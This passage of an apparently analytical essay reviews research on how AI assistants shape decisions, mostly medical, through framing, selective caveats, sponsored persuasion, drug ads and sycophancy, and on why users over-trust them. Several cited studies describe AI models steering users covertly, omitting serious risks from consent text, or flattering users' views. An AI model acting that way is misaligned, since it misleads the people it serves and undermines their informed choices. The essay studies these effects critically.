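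Errors in adding up the figures may not explain every framing effect. The gap was 61 percentage points in the first Italian experiment, compared with 17 in the American original, so misreading may have played a smaller part in 1982. Macchi and Zulato also cite an earlier experiment in which the frame still mattered when the deaths were listed separately for each period. But if an assistant gives the roofer cumulative complication rates for one, two and five years, all correctly copied from a good trial, the roofer may still get the total wrong.

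The choice of frame can also convey an opinion. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have argued that speakers do not choose between equivalent descriptions at random, and that listeners know this. For example, a person is more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. Similarly, a surgeon who says that 90 in 100 survive could have said that 10 die, and a patient may take the choice as a sign that the surgeon thinks well of the operation. Reacting to that sign is reasonable, because the surgeon's opinion is worth having. But an assistant's wording may reflect only common phrases in its training data or the user's own words, so a patient could infer a professional opinion that nobody holds.

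### Counsellors who try not to steer

Genetic counsellors, the traditional model for an information-only role, often deal with decisions about pregnancy, where a practitioner's opinion would be especially unwelcome. Yet *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations*, a 2024 paper on counselling about the risk that a new mutation will recur, reports that several researchers doubt counsellors can avoid guiding their clients. The relationship between practitioner and client is unequal, and practitioners can unintentionally steer clients by how they frame a risk.

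*Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland*, also published in 2024, reports interviews with doctors about what being non-directive means. Some said it meant presenting the data as neutrally as they could, with few value-laden words, and offering every option on an equal footing, including those they disapproved of. Several admitted that this was not always easy for someone with a strong opinion.

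Clients do not always want neutrality either. *‘It’s a nightmare’*, an interview study about genome sequencing in children, describes parents who kept asking experts "What would you do?" Some experts never answered. Others answered if the parents seemed very helpless or had little time. Still others told the parents what other families had chosen, which is the same kind of hint as telling the roofer that "most patients in your position choose surgery".

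Susan Michie and colleagues also analysed transcripts of genetic consultations in 1997 and found that counsellors regularly gave advice and expressed evaluations, despite the ideal of neutrality. It is less certain whether this changes what clients decide. Healthy Male, an Australian health organisation, states that the outcome of a pregnancy can depend on which type of professional counsels the parents after a prenatal diagnosis of Klinefelter syndrome, a condition in which a boy has an extra X chromosome. One plausible explanation is that a doctor who thinks well of life with the condition says more about its milder side. Another is that parents inclined to continue the pregnancy are more likely to see a genetic specialist.

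Even if the counsellor's profession does make the difference, that would not prove distortion, because one group of parents may have received a better explanation than the other. But Healthy Male adds that many healthcare providers may not have an up-to-date understanding of the condition, which gives some reason to suspect distortion. If parents end a pregnancy because of an outdated description, they have not been left to decide for themselves, even if the doctor carefully avoided giving an opinion.

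### Balanced information changes choices too

Patient decision aids show that information can change choices for the better. These leaflets, videos or websites set out the options for a particular medical decision, with the benefits and harms of each, and often include exercises to help patients work out what matters to them. Dawn Stacey and colleagues have reviewed trials of these aids, most recently in 2024, for Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence. They found that people who used an aid knew more about their options, understood the risks more accurately and more often made a choice that matched their values. In earlier editions of the review, they also found that somewhat fewer people chose major elective surgery after using an aid.

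The aids probably did not turn patients against surgery, because patients who used them also knew more and made choices that better matched their values. If researchers had recorded only the fall in operations, a surgeon might reasonably have suspected such a bias. In a framing effect, by contrast, the choice changes while the facts available to the patient stay the same.

This good record does not automatically apply to AI assistants. A decision aid is a fixed document, so experts can review every sentence before a patient sees it, but they cannot do this for answers that an assistant composes on the spot.

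### What assistants mention and what they leave out

The best evidence that slanted answers from an assistant affect real decisions comes from a hospital in Sichuan, China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered an assistant to half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors in June 2025. The sample covered 11,666 visits. Patients could describe their symptoms to the assistant and ask it questions before the visit, with a constant on-screen reminder that it did not replace professional medical advice.

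The assistant was far more cautious about medicines than about diagnostic tests. It attached a warning to mentions of ordinary medicines 69.7% of the time, antibiotics 87.6% of the time and traditional Chinese medicine 90.8% of the time. When it brought up tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. It also often raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned medicines in 11.4% of their messages, but the assistant discussed them in 58.9% of its replies, and the figures for tests were similar.

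Patients' treatment changed in the same direction. Among those with access, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share that included a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Because only 17% of the patients offered the assistant used it, Chen and colleagues estimate much larger effects on actual users, with prescriptions falling by 27 points and testing rising by 16. Doctors still made every decision, and the changes were concentrated among those who described themselves as open to what patients say.

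The assistant recommended tests, so this was not a trial of pure information. What it said about medicines was closer to that. Warnings about the side effects of antibiotics are usually true, but the assistant hardly ever mentioned the drawbacks of tests, including cost and false alarms. Chen and colleagues think the pattern reflects legal risk. A patient harmed by a medicine might sue the developer, while the patient and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it.

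It is unclear whether the patients made worse decisions. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe, so some of the prescriptions patients did not get were probably unnecessary. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though this could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the overall effect was good, which seems right. They have shown that a one-sided selection of warnings strongly influenced patients, but showing that it distorted their decisions would require evidence that they went without drugs they needed or had tests they would not have wanted.

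Leaving out a serious risk is a clearer failing. TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?* (2026) summarises a case study by Rudra and colleagues, who had ChatGPT-5 write three consent texts for the first human trial of a cancer drug. One prompt was standard, one demanded strict neutrality and one asked for a subtle nudge towards enrolling. The nudged text stressed close monitoring, the reversibility of side effects and the value of contributing to science. Both other texts disclosed the risks of bleeding and QT prolongation, a potentially dangerous change in the heart's electrical rhythm, but the nudged text omitted them.

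A volunteer who does not know that the drug can cause serious bleeding has been misinformed in the way that matters most, even if every sentence in the text is true. TU Braunschweig therefore understates the problem when it presents this as evidence of how much can change "without changing a single fact". However, the study compared three texts and did not measure anyone's decision. The omissions also came from a prompt that asked for persuasion, while the standard prompt produced a text that included the risks, so the case is best read as a demonstration of what a drug company could do.

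Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, point out that an assistant may also fail to mention something important, such as a risk, simply because it did not come up in the conversation. They suggest building the assistant into a consent system that presents every required fact at least once, while the assistant explains and elaborates. They also propose that an assistant should be no more and no less persuasive than the human researchers who now seek consent, and who may use vivid imagery and emotional language. This standard is fair but hard to apply, because enrolment also depends on things other than persuasion, such as how many staff are available to recruit.

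### Do more facts persuade more?

A long answer full of facts may be the most persuasive kind, even though it doesn't look manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and measured how far the conversations shifted their opinions. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. The training methods and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

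Dense information influences people, but that may be an improvement, because people ought to change their minds when they learn relevant facts. The loss of accuracy is distortion, and it is harder to catch when a response makes many claims, because few people will check thirty statements before they reply. The models were also trying to persuade people, and the topics were political. Someone who asks about a hernia has usually thought less about it than about immigration or taxes, which could make them easier to influence, but that is a guess.

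Accuracy alone would not solve the problem either. If ten facts favoured repairing a hernia and ten equally weighty ones favoured waiting, an answer that listed eight of the first kind and two of the second would pass any fact-check. A reader who took the list for a fair sample would reasonably conclude that surgery was the better choice, while one who knew how it had been compiled would discount the imbalance, much as the patients in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model discount "favourable".

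### When somebody pays for the answer

Advertising gives companies a reason to make answers lopsided on purpose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how this affects users. The researchers recruited 2,012 regular eBook readers and let each choose a book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or an assistant. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

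| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| First in ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in the assistant's list, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Assistant told to promote them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Assistant told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

Putting a book first had little effect on people's choices when the descriptions were neutral. Telling the assistant to persuade had a very large effect, which the warning and label did not significantly reduce. When no label was shown, only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive assistant noticed any bias.

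The assistant in this experiment did recommend books, and it praised the sponsored ones lavishly. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had attached caveats to the other books or described them in a flat, perfunctory way, and these tactics predicted choices better than praise did. Salvi and colleagues caution that the link may not be causal, because the models chose these tactics themselves as each conversation unfolded. If it is, rules against giving advice might not prevent this kind of influence. Caveats and short descriptions are information, so an assistant that never recommended anything could use both to make one option look like the only serious one.

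Because the sponsorship was random, it was unrelated to what the readers liked. The assistant clearly steered them, but it is less clear that it left them worse off. When participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, those who had met the persuasive assistant kept it about as often as everybody else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Most people would accept a slightly arbitrary choice of novel but would be more concerned about an arbitrary choice of pension fund or blood thinner. The experiment does not show whether they would be equally easy to steer on those decisions.

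Drug advertisements can change what a model recommends even when nobody instructs it to promote anything. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a study in which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with and without a real, clearly labelled advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, they went from never choosing the drug to choosing it every time. They mentioned the advertisement in fewer than a third of a sample of written answers.

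The researchers measured this effect only in models and did not examine whether any patient or doctor chose differently. The advertisements often shifted the models between drugs that were all clinically appropriate, rather than clearly towards bad treatments, so the shift would be easy to miss. The harm to a patient would be that advertising influenced a choice they believed was made on medical grounds. Two suitable drugs may differ in price or side effects, and the patient would have no reason to ask about the other one. An information-only assistant might show the same bias by naming the advertised drug first or describing it more fully, though the study tested only recommendations.

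Users may be able to undo some of this themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user's request for a table, about thirty tokens long, removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. Those cases, it says, still need a policy response. A table probably helps because it has the same columns for every option, which leaves the assistant less room to describe one in rich detail and dismiss another in a few words. It would not help with options the assistant left out.

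### Answers that lean towards the user

An assistant can also slant information towards what the user already seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the roofer hopes to avoid surgery and asks, "Is it true that many small hernias never cause trouble?" The assistant can truthfully say yes and explain why. A colleague with the same hernia who wants surgery asks whether waiting can end in an emergency operation, and also gets a truthful yes. Both finish the conversation more confident, but in opposite conclusions.

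Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human respondents and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed conflicts in their personal lives with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. These models judged people's behaviour, which goes well beyond providing information, and a quarrel with a friend is unlike a medical decision. Still, this result comes closer to distortion than most of the advertising results, because the participants grew more certain when a model agreed with them, and it would probably have agreed with the other side too.

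Sycophancy is also harder for users to resist than a sponsor's influence, because it supports the conclusion they were hoping for. Participants rated the sycophantic answers more highly and were more willing to reuse the model that gave them. Developers who train models on such ratings risk rewarding the roofer's assistant for agreeing with the roofer, unless they correct for this preference.

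## Why do people treat an assistant's answers as expert judgement?

Most people cannot check an answer about hernias, so they judge its source instead. Since Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss's experiments in 1951, researchers have repeatedly found that a message persuades more people when they believe its source is expert and trustworthy, qualities psychologists call source credibility. A source has epistemic authority for people who think it knows more than they do about the subject. Surgeons have this authority with patients because of their training, licence and experience. An assistant has no licence, and the roofer has probably never seen a study of how often it is right about hernias, so any impression of expertise must come largely from the answer itself.

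### Fluency, confidence and references

When a person explains something fluently and in detail, it is a fair sign that they know the subject, because an unfamiliar subject is hard to explain that way. It is a much weaker sign in a language model, which can produce a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises earlier research in which coherent language and a confident tone led people to overestimate how reliable a model was. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) trace part of the effect to the conversational norm that people should assert only what they believe and can support. They add that people judging a witness rely heavily on how confident the witness seems, even when the testimony contradicts itself.

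According to research summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), people rely on a model less when it expresses uncertainty and more when it explains its answers. They also notice inconsistent answers more easily than wrong ones. The roofer might therefore trust an assistant more if it repeats the same mistaken risk figure three times than if it corrects the figure.

References can help people judge an answer, but they can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which access to sources seemed to help people identify wrong answers, and another in which citations raised trust even though they gave the answer little support. The effect probably depends largely on whether people open the sources. Lack and colleagues cite a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked through to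 a source. This doesn't prove that the others believed the summary, since someone looking up a football score has little reason to click.

The format of the answers matters too, because an assistant merges sources that a search would list separately. If the roofer searched for hernia surgery, he or she might find a hospital's page recommending repair next to a forum post by someone who regrets it, and would have to decide which to believe. *Position* (2026), an essay on AI as an extension of the mind, argues that users who treat the merged answer as an oracle leave the assistant to judge who is credible. Lack and colleagues suggest that people also trust assistants because of an old assumption that machines are precise and objective, and because an assistant's conversational style makes it seem to understand as a person would. Both works offer arguments rather than experiments, but the mechanism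 is plausible.

### Does visible reasoning make an answer more convincing?

Many assistants now show some of their working before they answer, either as a full "reasoning trace" or as a summary, and to a user this can look like a doctor thinking aloud. Generating this intermediate text often improves the final answer, but the text does not always accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

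Even a few words about an assistant's expertise can change how people see it. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about a bad habit and an upsetting experience. Before each suggestion, some participants saw a panel for five seconds stating that the chatbot aimed to give expert guidance based on evidence. The suggestions were generated in the same way for everyone, yet participants who saw this panel described the chatbot as trustworthy and competent. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether the panel made anyone more likely to take the advice.

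Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closer to measuring reliance. They showed people with a high-school education an AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Few could solve the problems themselves, so they were in roughly the same position as a patient asking a medical question.

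| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces made people more willing to accept right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. That is an improvement, and it does not support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The one-sided explanation fits that conclusion better, but with 25 people in each group, its effect on wrong answers was about four extra mistakes in a hundred judgements. More worryingly, no version helped much, and people who saw the full trace still accepted more than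 half of the wrong answers.

Participants were also poor at telling whether a trace had helped them. Those who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. Those who found it unhelpful accepted far fewer answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in flawed reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, so a roofer who already wants surgery may be especially unlikely to notice a bad argument for it. Visible reasoning can also reduce trust: in *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display traces, some participants trusted the model less after seeing hesitation and rechecking in its reasoning, though most said they trusted it more.

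### Do people notice when an assistant is always wrong?

A record of being right is the best of these cues, because it is direct evidence of reliability. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use this cue. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). Participants then discussed five of their questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

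The first four conversations established the AI adviser's track record: depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The researchers assigned the AI a position on every question and instructed it to persuade as effectively as possible, using false information if necessary. They told participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

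The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser and experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experiment 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| AI, experiment 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| AI, experiment 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| AI, experiment 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Bare AI answer, experiment 3 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
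| Bare AI answer, experiment 3 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| AI, experiment 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Human, experiment 4 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant had been very unsure about, which is why nearly everyone switched. The third was a much harder test for the AI adviser because it ended with the question the participant had been most confidently right about. Anyone who followed the AI gave up a correct answer they had been, on average, 95% sure of.

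When participants received feedback, 67% followed the AI that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% followed the always-right AI and 48% followed the always-wrong one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. By then the always-wrong AI had argued for four wrong answers in a row, including two that contradicted correct answers participants felt sure of, but without feedback this record did not make them less likely to follow it.

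Even the result with feedback is only partly reassuring. Participants sensibly trusted the AI that had performed well, and two-thirds of them then abandoned a right answer because of it. Any adviser with a good record, including a human expert, can mislead people this way when it is wrong. But an assistant that is excellent on common hernias may be poor on a rare complication, and the roofer can infer little about how well it handles the complication from its record on common hernias.

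Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments trusted the AI from the start, although the researchers had expected them to start out wary and grow more trusting. Participants lost trust only when feedback exposed mistakes, and their opinions of the AI changed more than their behaviour did. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its final answer. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

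In real life, feedback is often slow or absent. If the roofer waits and no emergency follows, that doesn't show whether the assistant estimated the risk correctly, because an emergency is unlikely whether the risk is 2% or 10%.

### What conversation adds

Discussing an answer with the AI persuaded far more people than only reading it. In the third experiment, 42% of participants adopted the AI's wrong answer after a discussion, compared with 17% of those who only read a message saying that answer was correct. The label "AI" therefore explains only part of the effect, and the rest comes from what the AI wrote.

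The AI was also more persuasive than the human advisers. Across all the conversations in the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. On the first question, before either adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, while the humans persuaded 50%. But the human advisers were other participants, who had no special knowledge and often had to defend an answer they thought was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that people would follow an assistant's advice over a surgeon's.

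The transcripts give some idea of what impressed people. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Explicit appeals to authority were rare and, if anything, associated with failure to persuade. Flattery was associated with successful persuasion, even when Jones and colleagues looked only at the adviser's opening message, though the link may not be causal. Participants who said they knew more about a subject were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

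The AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but mainly with people who were already confident. It was about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade someone who was 90% sure of their answer when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People usually consult an assistant when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to recognise a bad answer.

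These were puzzles with no consequences, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. The first three experiments used American psychology students. Ordinary assistants also aren't instructed to defend whatever answer a researcher assigns, and their accidental mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than deliberate ones. The experiments show how easily people can defer to a bad adviser, but they don't measure how often people do so in medicine or law.

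### Does trust grow with use?

People return to the same assistant for months, and some assistants remember what they were told. An assistant that has details of the roofer's job, family and fears might come to seem like a trusted family doctor. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested personalisation over five days, during which 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a model for advice about their relationships. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's was given no information about them.

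Personalisation did not make people over-rely on the model. At the end, participants listed unusual uses for a household object with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were impossible. All three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. The group whose model remembered them may have accepted more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and needs repeating.

Repetition seemed to matter more. In every group, participants found the model more competent and useful as the days passed, and said they were more willing to take its advice. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend or an expert on the subject. This may be because a chatbot is less embarrassing to ask, rather than because they thought it knew best. The changes from one day to the next were small. Because everyone used a model, the trial also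 cannot separate the effect of using one from the effect of taking part in a daily study.

Five days is also too short to show much about how reliance changes over months. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure reliance right after people use a system. It describes one field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their growing trust may have been justified if they had learned where the AI failed. It is still unknown whether using a personalised assistant for months makes patients or litigants rely on it more.

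### Users who submit to the assistant

Some users treat an AI assistant as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call this "authority projection" in *Who's in Charge?* They looked for it in the 1.5 million Claude conversations, all from one week in December 2025, that Anthropic searched for distorted beliefs and decisions. An AI classifier graded each case as mild ("You're the expert on this"), moderate ("you know better than me") or severe (a declaration of complete submission). Users most often cast Claude as an expert, mentor or adviser, but others addressed it as a master, a god, a parent or a husband.

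Sharma and colleagues track authority projection because it may make harm more likely. They do not count it as a harm, since treating a doctor as an authority, for example, is usually sensible. Severe cases occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, but much less often than severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, which appeared in about 1 in 300.

The risk of distortion was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software. This potential was generally greater when users projected more authority onto Claude. In risky conversations, these users were also generally more likely to have visibly acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's lead. Their deference may not have been the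 cause, because someone in a crisis is more likely both to defer and to make choices they regret.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it, but above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

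Training on ratings therefore carries the same risk here as with sycophancy, and developers cannot learn from ratings about a harm that users have not noticed. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers. Users may also give high ratings because they have thought about a decision and want to hand it over, as some patients do with their doctors.

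### People who distrust the machine

There is also plenty of evidence that people trust computers too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion in 2015, after finding that people who saw a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one who did worse. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, and called this algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible if people expect a lot from machines and quickly lose trust in them after seeing errors.

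The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues fits this explanation. The AI persuaded 90% of participants after giving four right answers, but only 55% after giving two right and two wrong. For human advisers, the same difference in record lowered the figure from 51% to 45%. Mistakes reduced the AI's persuasiveness far more, but even the AI that had been wrong half the time was about as persuasive as the humans who had always been right. Recognising the AI as a machine did not put most people off, since 94% of those who talked to it correctly guessed what it was.

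People may also distrust an assistant before it makes any mistake. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the two groups with a personalised model were less willing than the third group to take the model's advice on the first day. The researchers suggest that people found it presumptuous for a machine to seem to know them. However, one of the personalised models relied on earlier conversations and had none yet, so its instructions to personalise may have made its advice worse or odder. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification, which is evidence that many users read the reasons.

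Scepticism does not necessarily help people decide when to rely on an answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of AI health information lowered people's trust in it but left them just as confident that they knew when to use it.

### When is it reasonable to defer?

Philosophers disagree about what a sensible person should do with an authority's judgement. Linda Zagzebski argues that it should replace the person's own reasons, a view called pre-emption. The main argument for this view is based on track records. Suppose the roofer would get 60% of yes-or-no questions about hernias right, an assistant would get 90% right, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 questions, they would disagree on 42, and the assistant would be right on 36 of those. The roofer would get 90 right by always adopting the assistant's answer, but only 75 by compromising and keeping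 their own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

On the rival view, one should weigh the authority's judgement as strong evidence alongside everything else one knows. Lange (2025) defends a version of this view for AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. In the example, weighing the evidence properly would lead the roofer to the same answers, because the odds favour the assistant by six to one whenever the two disagree. Only the roofer's confidence would change, to about 93% when they agree and 86% when they disagree.

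The views lead to different conclusions when the user knows something the authority does not. For example, the roofer may not have mentioned that the bulge no longer slips back when they lie down, which can be a warning sign. Someone who has set aside their own reasons might assume that the assistant had taken this into account. Lange thinks an AI's success makes that mistake especially tempting. Lack and colleagues describe a medical study in which an AI's explanation contradicted known facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

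Lange would have users defer to a proven AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- An equally reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

This is sensible advice, though in routine cases it differs little from pre-emption. It is also hard to follow. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who got no feedback sensed that the always-wrong AI made more mistakes than the always-right one, yet they adopted the final answers of both about equally often. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the standard, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to tell when something has gone wrong. Narrow systems for reading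 medical scans come closest. A general assistant that answers questions on hernias, divorce and pensions has a different record of accuracy on each subject, and its tone gives users little hint of where it is reliable.

Both views are about what to believe, and knowing more about hernias gives an assistant no authority over what the roofer wants. An information-only assistant is meant to keep to the facts, where deference is easiest to defend. But deciding whether a risk gets four sentences or half a sentence is partly a judgement about what matters, and a user who takes the assistant for an expert will probably defer to that judgement as well.

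## What happens to medical decisions when people consult an assistant?

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial that gave 1,298 adults written descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine that it was their own. Those who consulted an assistant chose the right kind of care no more often than those who did not. If people deferred to assistants as readily as the puzzle experiments suggest, those with a well-informed assistant should have chosen better.

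### Correct answers that never reach the decision

The trial used ten scenarios, covering conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each participant answered up to two of them. For each one, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions worth considering.

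Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. Assistant users chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

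The sixty-point gap between the models and their users is in naming conditions, and it may be somewhat inflated. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so a model that listed many had a better chance than participants, who listed 1.33 on average. The gap is much smaller for the decision about the level of care, because the models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time.

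| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The fall from the first row to the second happened mostly because users left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to raise anything else. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem, and another recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency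 line to a user in Britain.

Users also lost useful information after the model had answered. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but users included one in their final answer only about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

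This result counts against the idea that facts and options are enough. Nobody had told these models to withhold advice, but they often listed several possibilities, as an information-only assistant would. The users kept control of the decision and made it badly. Suppose the roofer reads that a lump that no longer slips back may be trapped bowel, but sees this listed beside a pulled muscle and a swollen gland and goes to bed. The information has failed to change a decision that it should have changed, but nobody has unduly influenced the roofer.

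Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on that task were unrelated to those of real people using the same model on the same scenario.

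The participants, however, were not ill and earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a one-paragraph description can convey, and has more reason to read the answer carefully. But fear could make people worse at describing their symptoms, so it is hard to say which way the artificial setting biased the result.

### Would newer assistants do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now far behind the best available. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with models from 2026. Newer models would presumably choose the right level of care more often, but the old ones already named a relevant condition almost every time when given the full details of the case. Improvement would therefore have to come largely from getting those details from users and getting users to remember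 and use the answer.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first of these problems the preformulation gap. Most medical tests of language models start from a clearly described case, whereas patients start from a worry that may be vague, understated or about the wrong thing. A doctor closes the gap by asking questions.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, had 13,917 users of the Fitbit app describe their symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant. One version only responded to what the user raised. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, using either the standard questions that medical students learn or questions the model chose. Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that only responded, meaning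 that their five suggestions included the clinician's diagnosis more often. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the standard questions and those the model chose.

The assistant's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors could not ask questions themselves. The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an older model, so a good interview evidently does not require the latest one. But Breda and colleagues scored only the assistant's diagnoses, not what people did about them. A better interview can draw out symptoms that users fail to mention, but it may not help users who read the right answer and ignore it.

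### Three-quarters say they followed the advice

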